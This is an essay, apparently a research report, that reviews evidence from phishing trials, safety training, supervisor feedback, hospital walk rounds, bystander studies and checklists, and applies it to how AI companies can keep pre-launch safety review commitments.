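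These percentages represent ten people, one person and two people, so the comparison between training and warning is shaky. The warning did at least as well on other measures, though, and its recipients clicked on significantly fewer links than those who saw the training page. In interviews, even people who had failed repeatedly thought they had learned nothing new from the training. The researchers conclude that the benefit came from the reminder and hardly at all from the content. I think copying in the manager is another possible cause, since employees may have been more careful once their boss knew. Requiring people who failed twice to complete the training brought no significant improvement, and neither did promising a box of chocolates for reporting a fake.

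Some interviewees also said they had mistaken the test for a real attack and taken the training page as proof that the company's IT department had stopped it. People who think a system is protecting them have less reason to be careful. Similarly, an engineer whose release software once blocked an unreviewed model could come to assume that it will block every one.

### Showing people a code of ethics

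Spotting a fake e-mail mostly takes attention, but deciding whether to report a problem or hold a product back takes more thought, so a written rule might help more there. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short cases based on real dilemmas. They told about half the participants that their imaginary employer followed the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and showed them a short version of it. They told the rest only that the employer had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any case.

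This trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In one case about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had the code chose the first of the two options, against 50% of the others, but even that gap was not significant after correcting for the number of cases tested. The comparison group had also just read that ethics mattered to the company. McNamara and colleagues mention several earlier studies in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and a few in which they didn't. A code that covers all of computing is also much vaguer than a rule that a retrained model needs a new review.

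Knowing a real story seemed to influence students more than the code did. One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. Nineteen students said they recognised it, and none of them would have built the cheating software, while the other students were significantly more willing to. Knowledge of the story was not randomly assigned, so the students who had it may just have cared more about such things. An AI company could test whether the story itself makes a difference by giving all new engineers the testing rule and also telling a random half of them about Microsoft's unreviewed test of GPT-4 in India. Six months later, it could ask both groups what they would do with a model that someone had retrained the night before launch.

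### Lectures and practice

Reviews of safety training in factories and hospitals and on building sites cover many more kinds of work. *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) combined 95 studies with 20,991 participants. It sorted training into three types by how actively learners took part: least in lectures, films and pamphlets, more in exercises with feedback, and most in hands-on practice. The more active the training, the more people learned and the fewer accidents and illnesses followed. The results for behavior at work were mixed, according to a summary in *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*. The summary also gives the reviewers' overall estimate that the most active methods were about three times as effective as the least active.

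Most of these studies were not randomised. A firm that pays for hands-on practice may also repair its ladders, so a drop in injuries may be partly due to the repairs rather than the training. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) found strong evidence that training changes how people work, but not enough evidence that it prevents injury or illness.

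The two reviews disagree: Burke and colleagues are most confident that training affects knowledge and accidents and less confident that it affects behaviour, while Robson and colleagues are most confident about behaviour. Yet training can hardly prevent accidents without changing what people do. The most likely explanation is that injuries are too rare for most careful trials to detect a difference. There are also few such trials. The Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of OHS education and training* counts 36 training programmes, two-thirds of which consisted of a single session, usually of two hours or less.

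A later study by Burke, reported in the trade magazine ISHN, found that interactive training had its greatest advantage over lectures and films in the most dangerous jobs. Burke suggested that acting out a disaster makes people dread it, and that this dread makes them want to learn. However, *Preparing medical first responders for crises*, a review of disaster training, found at least some positive results for every method, including lectures. Many of the studies it covered measured how confident or prepared trainees felt, which is a poor guide to what they would do in a disaster.

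### What a 99% completion rate leaves out

Companies can easily count who has finished a course, and laws and voluntary standards that call for training give them a reason to. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives a completion rate of 99% for the latest edition of Trust Code, a company-wide course on business conduct in which responsible AI is one of the most prominent topics. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft reveals that 99% of its employees completed mandatory training* reported the same figure from the company's first such report. Because the rate was 99% in both reports, it can't show whether employees know more than they used to.

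Under the simple fading model, if 99% of a company's staff completed a yearly course, an average of about 54% would know the rule. That assumes everyone who completes the course learns the rule, but some people will play the video without watching it. The hospital staff in San Diego also completed their yearly course at a high rate, and it made no detectable difference to what they clicked on. A course on conduct also may not cover the duties that matter on launch day.

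Other Microsoft figures relate more closely to employees' work. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on how AI agents could fail or be attacked, and in 2026 the company introduced different courses for different roles. It also has written procedures for 13 kinds of incident, which staff could rehearse. These figures still count only attendance and documents. The web summary of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* says that nearly 20,000 "engineers, policymakers, and customers" received training, but that total doesn't show how many were engineers.

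A more useful figure would be the share of engineers who could still answer a question about a retrained model three months after the course. It would certainly be lower than 99%, and a company might be reluctant to publish it, but managers could learn from whether it rose or fell.

### Courses, onboarding, drills and prompts

The evidence for yearly courses is weak, at least for the usual online kind. They may still be useful for telling people that a rule exists or has changed. But a company that relies on them alone will miss many newcomers. In the earlier example of a fast-growing company, 750 of the 1,600 employees joined during the first year, and a course held every January would have missed all of them.

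Onboarding would reach new engineers in their first week, but none of these trials compared people who had it with people who didn't. The Swiss company taught all new staff about phishing and gave them yearly refreshers, yet many still fell for the tests. New engineers also have a lot to learn that week, and most of it is more urgent to them than a rule they may not need for months. Repeating the lesson shortly before an engineer first works on a release would probably help.

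Drills have better support, since they involve the active practice that did well in Burke's review and also remind people that the danger is real. A fake phishing e-mail is a small drill. An AI company could run a similar one for releases by putting a dummy model with an outdated review into the queue and seeing whether anyone stops it before the last step. Managers would learn how many people acted on the rule, which they can't learn from a quiz. They would have to explain afterwards that it was a drill, or some engineers might draw the wrong lesson, as the Swiss employees did.

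Prompts at the moment of decision have the strongest evidence, and they suit the launch-day problem well. Release software can compare a model with the signed review, whereas an e-mail filter can only estimate whether a message is suspicious. The prompt could be one sentence with the name of a reviewer to call, since the longer warnings in the phishing trial did no better. Like a surgical checklist, it would bring up the rule without anyone having to remember it. If the software flagged every trivial change, however, engineers would soon dismiss the prompts without reading them.

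Unlike training, prompts also require somebody to foresee the situation and write a prompt for it. Probably nobody at OpenAI, for example, had prepared a warning about agents using a message board. In unforeseen situations, people need to understand the commitment's purpose, and practice on varied cases is more likely than a pop-up to teach them that.

### From phishing to release decisions

Phishing trials are a better guide to some parts of a release decision than to others. An employee decides about an e-mail alone, in seconds, and usually gains nothing by getting it wrong. A release decision takes days and involves several people, some of whom badly want the release to go ahead. They all have time to look up the rule, so inattention should be less of a problem, but those who want the release have a motive to interpret the rule loosely. Phishing trials don't test whether reminders work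 on people with such a motive.

Prior knowledge also differs. Nearly all of these employees had heard about phishing many times before researchers tested them, so another lesson had little to add. An engineer may never have heard that retraining makes a review void, and a single clear explanation could be all she needs. The poor results of phishing courses are therefore weak evidence against giving her one.

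Small improvements can also be worth more in a release than against phishing. If 20 people receive a phishing e-mail, the criminals need only one of them to click. At the rates in the warning trial, and assuming that people act independently, the chance that nobody clicks is about 12% without a warning and 48% with one. Even though the warning cuts clicks by nearly two-thirds, someone still clicks about half the time. But where a single objection can stop a launch, as in the earlier survey example, the company needs only one engineer to object.

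Two findings do seem to carry over, namely that people skim or skip material that interrupts their work, and that a prompt during a task works better than a course taken months earlier. A large company could test prompts on its own releases. If 10% of releases skip a required second review and a prompt would halve that share, a trial would need about 430 releases with the prompt and 430 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 AI products and features in the year to June 2026, so it could finish such a trial in months.

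Nobody can run that trial on decisions to halt a model's development, because a company may face one only once in several years, or never. The nearest substitute is a rehearsal in which executives, managers and engineers work through an invented case without knowing what the test results will be. Observers could record who raised the commitment, how long it took, and whether anyone looked for a way around it. A good performance wouldn't prove much, because people are braver when no money is at stake. But executives who can't find the rule in a rehearsal are unlikely to find it under pressure, so a bad performance would be more informative.

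## Trials of leadership messages

Staff learn how much their leaders care about a safety commitment from both what leaders say and what they do. Executives give speeches and send memos, direct supervisors talk to their teams every day, and leaders at all levels decide which work to reward, fund or postpone. Researchers have tested supervisors' daily talk fairly well, in factories and on building sites, and executives' visits in hospitals. There is much less evidence on speeches and rewards.

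### What supervisors talk about

Dov Zohar, whose 1980 survey of Israeli factories started research on safety climate, later tried to change the climate at a metal-processing plant by giving supervisors weekly feedback for eight weeks (*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, 2002). Researchers asked workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor, then told the supervisor how many of those conversations had been about safety. The supervisors' managers saw the same figures and made clear that safety was a high priority. The supervisors of 18 work groups received this feedback, and those of another 18 did not.

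According to *A Targeted Review of Safety Culture Interventions* (Beckel, Yetter and Worthington, 2026), written for the US aviation regulator, the share of conversations about safety rose from 9% to 58%, and the share of workers wearing earplugs rose from 25% to 73%. Both were still at the new level five months later. Injuries fell in the groups with feedback. Beckel and colleagues report that injuries rose in the other groups, but Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, describe those groups' results as unchanged.

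The workers presumably knew about earplugs already, so the trial is better evidence that supervisors' talk gets people to follow a rule than that it makes them aware of one. The trial also changed two things at once, because each supervisor received the figures and had a boss watching them.

Zohar and Luria repeated the experiment at three more companies, giving feedback every two weeks for three months and then following the teams for another four months. They also gave senior managers summaries.

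| Site | Conversations that touched on safety | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oil refinery, refining section | 35% to 70% | 20% to nearly zero |
| Oil refinery, canning and distribution | 25% to 65% | 30% to nearly zero |
| Pasta and baked goods plant | 54% to 68% | 16% to nearly zero |
| Dairy plant | 15% to nearly 50% | Fell to about 30% |

None of these sites had a control group. The researchers report strong correlations between supervisors' talk and workers' behaviour, but any two things that change steadily over the same months will correlate. At the refinery and the dairy, supervisors talked about safety even more after the feedback stopped. Zohar and Luria take this as a sign that managers had redefined the supervisors' job, though something else at those companies may have caused the improvement from the start.

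Workers at the dairy were supposed to keep certain doors shut. By the end of the trial, they still jammed them open about 40% of the time, because anyone pushing a cart had to stop, open the door, go through, stop again and close it. This rule was the most inconvenient to follow, and compliance with it improved least. Holding back a launch is a far bigger sacrifice for an AI company than closing a door is for a dairy worker, so talk alone may do even less at an AI company.

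The best of these trials, Zohar and Polachek's *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (2014), covered 26 teams at a company that makes steel and aluminium sections for large structures. Thirteen randomly chosen supervisors got two feedback sessions six weeks apart. Students phoned workers and asked what had seemed important to the supervisor in their last conversation. Two outside safety consultants, who didn't know which supervisors had been chosen, inspected every team's work area before and after.

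| Measure | Teams with feedback | Other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in the last conversation (1–3) | 1.84 to 2.78 | 1.68 to 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in the last conversation (1–3) | 2.27 to 1.41 | 2.38 to 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 |
| Inspectors' score (1–10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 |

The inspectors' scores are the most convincing evidence, since workers who know what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want. Supervisors also talked less about speed, and their workers reported a lighter workload. The researchers don't say what happened to output. If it fell, the company might not have kept the new habits for long.

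The researchers had planned to return after a year but had to cancel when the company changed owners, so the last measurements came about two months after the feedback ended. One supervisor who was about to retire refused to take part, and the researchers swapped his team with one from the control group, which slightly weakens the random assignment. The published scores for a third topic, teamwork, go as low as 0.77 on a scale that starts at 1, so at least some of them must be wrong.

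The trial is also smaller than it looks. Teammates share a supervisor and tend to give similar answers, so 12 workers from one team provide less information than 12 from different teams. A standard correction is

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of workers, m is the number per team and r is the share of the variation in answers that lies between teams. With 313 workers, about 12 per team and r between 0.14 and 0.20, the trial has roughly as much information on safety climate as 100 to 120 unrelated workers would provide.

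A Danish trial on building sites had even fewer groups. Pete Kines and colleagues (2010), in *Improving construction site safety through leader-based verbal safety communication*, followed five work gangs for 42 weeks. They coached the foremen of two gangs and gave these foremen feedback every two weeks. At the start, workers reported that safety came up in 6% to 16% of their conversations with foremen. Across the two coached gangs, that share rose by a factor of 4.6, but one gang accounted for most of the rise. Observers' ratings of site safety improved by 7% and 12% in the two gangs and did not change significantly in the other three. Only one of the seven dimensions of safety climate improved, and in only one coached gang.

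There are ten ways to choose two gangs from five, so even if Kines and colleagues had chosen the coached gangs at random, they would have had a one-in-ten chance of picking the two that were going to improve most anyway. Their results agree with Zohar's but wouldn't persuade many people by themselves.

Training supervisors without giving them feedback seems to do less. Beckel and colleagues describe a study of 20 construction companies in which supervisors took a two-and-a-half-hour course on safety leadership. Afterwards the supervisors said they understood the subject better and intended to use what they had learned, but the researchers found no measurable change among the workers.

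### One message, many teams

None of these researchers tested a speech by giving it to some staff and not to others. Zohar and Polachek's trial came closest, though not by design. Before it began, the manufacturing manager told all 26 supervisors at a meeting that management supported the project, which was meant to close the gap between the company's safety policy and what happened on the shop floor. The control supervisors heard this speech but got no feedback. Their workers then noticed only slightly more emphasis on safety, and their safety climate hardly changed. Because every supervisor heard the speech, it may have had a small effect that the trial couldn't isolate, but it did much less than the speech and feedback together.

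Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, explain why a message from the top might have so little effect. In their model, top managers set policies and procedures, and supervisors turn these into instructions for particular jobs. No procedure covers every situation, and safety often conflicts with speed, so supervisors must use judgement. Workers learn the real priority from what their supervisor does in those conflicts. If a supervisor tells them to skip a safety step whenever production falls behind, they will learn that speed comes first, even if the written policy puts safety first.

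To test the model, they surveyed 3,952 workers in 401 groups at 36 manufacturing plants. Workers answered separate questions about top management and about their own supervisor, and observers later recorded how safely each group worked. The company's climate had a correlation of 0.41 with the group's climate, and the group's climate had a correlation of 0.38 with safe behaviour. If top management influenced behaviour only through supervisors, the correlation between company climate and behaviour should be about

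0.41 × 0.38 ≈ 0.16

The actual figure was 0.20. Once the researchers accounted for the group's climate and how hazardous the plant was, the company's climate was no longer significantly linked to behaviour.

In a typical plant, the groups' scores had a standard deviation of 0.60 on the five-point scale. If the average was 3.4, about two-thirds of the groups would score between 2.8 and 4.0, even though they all worked for the same top managers. Differences between groups were smaller where workers agreed about management's priorities and where the work followed detailed procedures. Of the groups whose scores were far from the company's, 84% scored higher. Top managers may tolerate supervisors who are stricter than the policy more readily than those who are laxer, at least while the strictness costs the company little.

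The study is a survey, so it can't prove that supervisors cause the differences. Workers in a well-run group may rate everyone above them more generously. But its results fit the feedback trials, in which changing supervisors' behaviour did improve the climate. Zohar and Luria suggest that managers at every level interpret the policy before passing it down. If so, an extra layer with the same correlation of 0.41 would reduce the link between top management and the work to about 0.06. At an AI company, the chief executive's speech about testing might affect two teams very differently, depending on whether their managers have ever postponed anything for a reviewer.

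### When executives visit

Executives can bypass the layers of management between them and their staff by visiting staff themselves. Many hospitals have tried this, under names such as "walk rounds" and "management by walking around". Executives visit a ward, ask what might harm patients, and promise to address it.

Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, ran a randomised trial at one large teaching hospital in Texas. Six executives made three monthly visits to 11 units, while 12 other units had none. Afterwards, nurses in the visited units averaged 78.3 out of 100 for safety climate, against 77.9 in the others, which is no real difference. The executives had asked attendees to tell two colleagues about the visit, but this apparently didn't spread the effect.

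Thomas and colleagues nevertheless call the rounds promising, because the 85 nurses in the visited units who remembered attending scored 81.0, while the 198 nurses in the control units who hadn't attended scored 74.9. But attendance wasn't randomized. The rounds took place during the day, so night staff missed them, and some nurses were too busy or not interested. The published averages also imply that the remaining nurses in the control units scored about 82, higher than the nurses who attended. Some of them had joined a round while working elsewhere, and others weren't sure whether they had. Cheerful nurses may be more likely to remember a visit, or to think one happened.

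One question in this survey comes close to measuring awareness as defined here. It asked nurses whether they knew the proper channels for questions about patient safety. About 94% of those who attended said yes, compared with 90% of the non-attenders in the control units, but the difference wasn't significant. The gap was much larger when nurses were asked whether senior leaders listened to them, at 71% against 54%. If the visits had any effect, it was more on nurses' opinions of their leaders than on their knowledge of the safety channels.

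A larger trial had a worse result. *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (Tucker and Singer, 2013) studied a programme at 20 randomly chosen American hospitals. For 18 months, senior managers visited work areas, held safety meetings with staff, and tried to fix the problems they heard about. Before and after the programme, nurses rated on a five-point scale whether quality and safety were improving. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the 56 visited areas and stayed at about 3.8 in 138 areas at hospitals without the programme. After adjusting for differences between the hospitals, the researchers found that the programme lowered the score by 0.17.

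The harm is small, and the margin of error runs from almost nothing to about a third of a point. It was also measured through nurses' opinions, because the hospitals wouldn't share their records of safety incidents. The nurses may have become more critical because the visits made them think about problems. Still, a programme that took up so much of senior managers' time ought to have produced some improvement.

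Tucker and Singer suspect that the visits backfired when managers asked for problems and then didn't fix them. Staff who describe a problem expect action. If none follows, they conclude the question was for show and may say nothing next time. Singer told Relias Media, in *Popularity of safety walks surges*, that asking without acting creates "a negative spiral around safety culture". In one emergency department, a manager spent a whole meeting getting staff to rank their problems and left no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of them, and its score fell from 4.4 to 3.0. On a ward in another hospital, nurses complained that the medication room was too small for two people. Managers moved it to a larger room, and the score rose from 3.6 to 4.7.

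The explanation is plausible, but the trial's figures only partly support it. The areas acted on about 60% of their problems on average, and those that acted on more did hardly any better, with a correlation of 0.08. Areas did better when they made senior managers responsible for more of the problems. An increase of 23 percentage points in that share went with a gain of about 0.18 points. (The paper's text gives this gain as 0.79, which seems to be the gain from going from none of the problems to all of them.) These comparisons weren't randomised, and each survey covered only about five nurses per area, so a few unhappy people could account for some of the largest changes.

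The Texas hospital is also hard to explain this way. It had acted on eight of the 12 main problems before the second survey, but the climate in the visited units was no better than elsewhere. Perhaps the fixes were too minor, or too few nurses connected them with the visits. A nurse who never hears that the hospital has fixed a problem has much the same reason to be disappointed as one whose problem is still there. So an executive at an AI company who asks engineers for their safety worries should probably ask for fewer than she can handle, and tell the engineers what she did about each.

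### Alcoa under Paul O'Neill and afterwards

The best-known story about what leaders reward comes from the aluminium company Alcoa. When Paul O'Neill became chief executive in 1987, he told investors that his priority was worker safety and his goal was zero injuries. According to Charles Duhigg's *The Power of Habit* (2012), the head of a unit had to report any injury to O'Neill within 24 hours, with a plan to prevent it from happening again, and only managers who accepted this system were promoted. In 1996 O'Neill dismissed a senior executive whose staff had dealt with dangerous fumes at a Mexican plant but hadn't reported them.

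Alcoa's rate of injuries that cost a worker at least a day fell from 1.86 per 100 workers in 1987 to about 0.2 in 2000, when O'Neill left. By 2012 it was about 0.125, so his priority seems to have lasted after he left. But injuries were falling across US manufacturing too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' rate for the sector, which also includes less serious injuries, went from 11.9 per 100 workers in 1987 to 9.0 in 2000 and 4.3 in 2012.

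| Period | Fall at Alcoa | Fall in US manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–2000, under O'Neill | 89% | 24% |
| 2000–2012, after O'Neill | 38% | 52% |

Alcoa's safety record improved far more than other manufacturers' under O'Neill and less than theirs afterwards, though it didn't slip back. The later result doesn't mean that his successors neglected safety, since a company with almost no injuries has little room to improve. The later comparison is also rougher because new federal rules on recording injuries took effect in 2002.

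One company's history can't show whether a leader's priority outlasts the leader. O'Neill's successor, Alain Belda, had worked at Alcoa since 1969 and had been his deputy, so for years the company had a chief executive who had learned the job under him. Alcoa also bought two large competitors between 1998 and 2000, which changed the workforce covered by its injury figures. Managers who know that the chief executive will hear about an injury may prevent it or be tempted not to record it. People also tell the story because it turned out well, and other chief executives may have made the same speech and achieved nothing.

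We also can't tell from Alcoa which of O'Neill's actions mattered, because he gave the speech, changed the reporting rules, chose whom to promote and dismissed an executive, all at the same company. A better test would follow many firms through a change of chief executive. One study summarised by Beckel and colleagues used airline data from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016 and found fewer accidents at airlines whose chief executives had served longer. That might mean that a safety priority suffers when leaders change often, but chief executives can also lose their jobs because of a crash.

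### Praising safety and setting short launch dates

No trial of leaders' messages at an AI company appears to be public, so applying these studies to one requires inference. Suppose a chief executive tells all staff on Monday that no launch is worth skipping the tests. The launch is on Thursday, but the model won't be finished until Wednesday and the review takes two working days. The product manager mentions Thursday in every meeting that week. The engineers will probably conclude that the date is the real priority and that the chief executive's message was a formality.

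Engineers would have better evidence of their leaders' priorities if they saw what happened when a safety review ran late. Zohar and Luria (2004), in *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices*, found that the way supervisors handled safety priorities predicted their groups' climate. The study was of army units and was not a trial, but it suggests that a short deadline does little damage if leaders reliably move it when reviewers need more time. If they never move it, praise for safety could do harm by teaching engineers to discount what leaders say about commitments. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about monitoring and were told that testing had to stay on schedule, which gave them little reason to rely on speeches afterward.

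Differences between AI companies and factories could weaken this inference. Engineers can read the chief executive's posts and the company's safety framework themselves, so they may depend less on a supervisor's interpretation. But they can usually also see the launch calendar, so a short deadline is one of the few messages from senior leaders that reaches everyone unchanged.

A large company could test this cheaply by randomly choosing half of its product managers and telling them every two weeks how often their engineers had heard them mention the review, and how often the deadline. Their bosses would see the figures too. Zohar and Polachek needed only two graduate students with about an hour's training to give the feedback. The company could then compare how often each half sent late changes back to the reviewers. It should also record how often launch dates moved, because a product manager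 who can't change the date may just learn to mention the review more often and still launch on schedule.

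## Evidence on spreading responsibility across a firm

An AI company with 30 product teams and money for 30 safety staff could put them all in one central team that checks every launch, or place one in each product team.

A central team can notice that two products share a flaw, or that a model's skills in biology and hacking are more worrying together than apart. Constantin feared OpenAI had lost this complete view when it reportedly split up its Preparedness team. A central team's members don't answer to a product manager with a deadline, and engineers know where to find them. But an executive can close the team with one decision, and until then everyone else may think of safety as that team's job. A safety person inside a product team hears about a late retraining as it happens, and if she leaves, the other teams still have their own safety people. But her boss wants to launch, and if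 the company describes her duty vaguely, nobody may end up responsible for it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two arrangements can fail. Suppose a company has 20 launches in two years. A central team checks every launch while it exists, but there is a 20% chance that the company closes it during that time. If each product team has its own safety person instead, and she stays for four years on average and takes four months to replace, the team has no safety person for 4 months in every 52.

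| Arrangement | Share of launches nobody checks | Chance that someone checks all 20 | Chance that checking stops everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | 10% | about 80% | 20% |
| One person in each product team | 8% | about 20% | Almost none |
| Both | under 1% | about 90% | Almost none |

The average losses are similar, but they are distributed differently. The central team usually misses nothing but occasionally disappears, while the people in product teams miss one or two launches in most two-year periods but almost never all disappear together. Having both takes twice as many people but is far better, because a launch goes unchecked only if the central team has gone and the product team's post is empty. The calculation also assumes that everyone in a safety job speaks up when they should, which is less certain when several people could speak up.

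### When anyone could act

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) reports the classic experiment on spreading responsibility. Students at New York University sat alone in small rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. All the other voices were recordings. In one recording, a young man who had mentioned that he was prone to seizures began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone was on at a time, so a student couldn't know what the other listeners were doing.

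| Other listeners the student believed in | Students | Reported the fit before it ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses the paper's formula for the probability that at least one of n listeners reports, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability that each listener does. By the end of the fit, the victim was about as likely to get help with five listeners as with one, because the extra people made up for each person's reluctance, but he would have waited longer for it. After 45 seconds, about half the students who thought they were alone had gone for help, but none of those who thought there were four others had. A similar delay could hurt the company in the launch-day example, if the first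 engineer to object does so an hour after the release.

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still trying to decide whether to respond. An engineer who says nothing about a retrained model may likewise be worried about it but unsure whether it is her responsibility to raise it.

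Colleagues can usually see each other, so they can ask whether anyone has told the reviewers, but they can also take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. In another experiment that Latané and Darley published in 1968, smoke came into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, compared with one in ten of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

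Later work has qualified these findings. The story that inspired them, in which 38 witnesses watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964 and did nothing, was badly wrong. *bystander apathy*, a page from an online psychology textbook, notes that the psychologists who publicised the errors still found the experiments persuasive. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined studies of more than 7,000 people and found a moderate effect, which was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three cities. At least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time, and someone was more likely to step in when more people were there. But engineers are probably more like the students in the experiments than the bystanders in the footage, because a retrained model in a release queue isn't obvious in the way a street fight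 is.

Asking a particular person to help makes a large difference, which is encouraging for companies. In 1975 Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a portable radio on a New York beach. When the owner had only spoken to the person on the next blanket, 4 of 20 people tried to stop the thief. When the owner had asked that person to watch the radio, 19 of 20 did. A Dartmouth website repeats the usual advice for someone who needs help in a crowd, which is to address one person directly.

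A company can involve everyone in safety by giving each person a different duty, rather than telling them all that "safety is everyone's responsibility", which gives nobody a specific task. For example, the engineer who retrains a model tells the reviewers, the product manager confirms that the reviewers have signed the final version, and the executive refuses to launch without that confirmation. Each of them knows that nobody else will do their part. The drawback is that people who know a duty belongs to one colleague may stop paying attention to it, so it may be missed when that colleague is away.

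### What is left when the keeper goes

Companies have several ways of assigning such duties, and a keeper's departure affects each of them differently.

| Design | How it works | What survives the keeper | What may go with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner with a deputy | One person answers for the commitment and another can act for her | Authority and working knowledge | Influence, if both depended on the same executive |
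| Champions | Someone in each product team looks after safety alongside other work | The commitment in every other team | The commitment in her own team |
| Three lines | Managers run the risk, risk staff monitor it, auditors check both | Two groups whose jobs include asking about it | Knowing which question to ask |
| Authority to stop work | People involved in a release can halt it | The right to object | The example of someone who used it |
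| Check in the release software | The software refuses a model without a valid review | The block | The reason for the block, and the skill to update it |

Appointing a deputy is the cheapest of these measures. If an owner stays four years on average and takes three months to replace, her post is empty for about three weeks in an average year. If a deputy leaves and is replaced at the same rate, independently of the owner, both posts are empty at the same time for little more than a day a year. This helps only if the deputy can do the job, so the deputy should probably run every fourth or fifth review while the owner is still there. There appears to be no trial of deputies, but appointing one seems unlikely to do much harm.

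### Champions

Software companies have long used security champions. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022), which draws partly on industry webinars, describes a security champion as a developer who pays special attention to security and passes knowledge between her team and the specialists. The role is meant to close a communication gap between the two. Where developers don't want to take responsibility for security, or it is unclear who has it, the paper suggests teams that mix developers with security staff instead.

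This is advice from practitioners rather than a measured result. Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 experts from 12 companies for *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* and found that a lack of security awareness was still one of the main obstacles, along with complexity, unsuitable processes and a shortage of skilled people. The interviews weren't designed to compare companies with and without champions, so this finding doesn't show whether champions help.

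There is even less evidence on responsible-AI champions, and many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed were volunteers. To give a champion real responsibility and not just a title, a company would have to write down what she must check, reduce her other work, give her a contact outside the product team for when her manager disagrees, and appoint a successor before she moves on. A large company could test champions by assigning them to a random half of its product teams, much as it could test feedback to product managers.

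### Three lines

Banks divide responsibility more formally. In the three-lines model, the managers who run a business also manage its risks. Separate risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board. Measure 8.1 of the EU code divides responsibility in much the same way.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would be responsible for managing risk at an AI company. At a research laboratory, project leaders would manage the risks of their own work and answer, through their managers, to one executive in charge of research or products. Only one executive would hold this responsibility because splitting it among several can dilute it. A chief risk officer would be solely accountable for the risk management process. The auditors would report to directors, who otherwise know mainly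 what the executives tell them.

Schuett also argues that a large company should expand its existing risk team rather than create a new one for AI, since two teams might each leave a risk to the other. He mostly advises against giving the monitoring role to technical safety or policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. OpenAI instead has a Safety Advisory Group made up of safety leaders. They understand the models far better than a typical compliance department does, so OpenAI's choice seems reasonable, provided somebody else audits the group.

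The model is popular. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% reported that their organisations followed it, and in a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% did. Its popularity grew after the 2008 financial crisis, although the crisis was partly a failure of risk management. Schuett found no good studies of whether the model reduces risk. The closest evidence he cites is a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. Managers who have just been through an audit might well believe that risk has fallen even if it hasn't.

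He believes randomised trials of such arrangements aren't feasible. That is probably right for the whole model, but Zohar and Polachek randomised supervisors within one company, and an AI company could just as easily choose at random which teams its auditors visit first.

Schuett quotes a common criticism of the model, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Another objection, which may matter more on launch day, is that risk staff may see only what the product team chooses to show them, and an auditor who relies on the same documents will see no more. If an engineer retrains an AI system after it has been reviewed and doesn't mention it, neither group will hear of the change before the release. Auditors could still discover months later that, for example, one release in ten differed from the version the reviewers had signed, which an AI company's board would want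 to know.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist builds safety checks into an operation. The operating team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points, checking, for example, the patient's identity and that antibiotics are given on time. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared about 3,700 patients before the checklist was introduced with about 4,000 afterwards at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11% to 7%.

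Ontario then required its hospitals to use checklists. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a drop of 8.5% that wasn't statistically significant, and complications hardly changed. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* contrasts this drop in deaths with much larger ones elsewhere. The margin of error allowed for a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, so checklists may have reduced deaths in Ontario, but by far less than the near-halving in the earlier study.

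Other results fall in between. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found no consistent benefit. In Scotland, where hospitals adopted the checklist as part of a national safety programme, deaths after surgery fell by 36.6%, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Deaths fell much faster while hospitals were introducing the checklist than before, and patients who didn't have surgery showed no such improvement. A general improvement in Scottish health therefore probably doesn't explain the fall, but other parts of the programme may have contributed to it.

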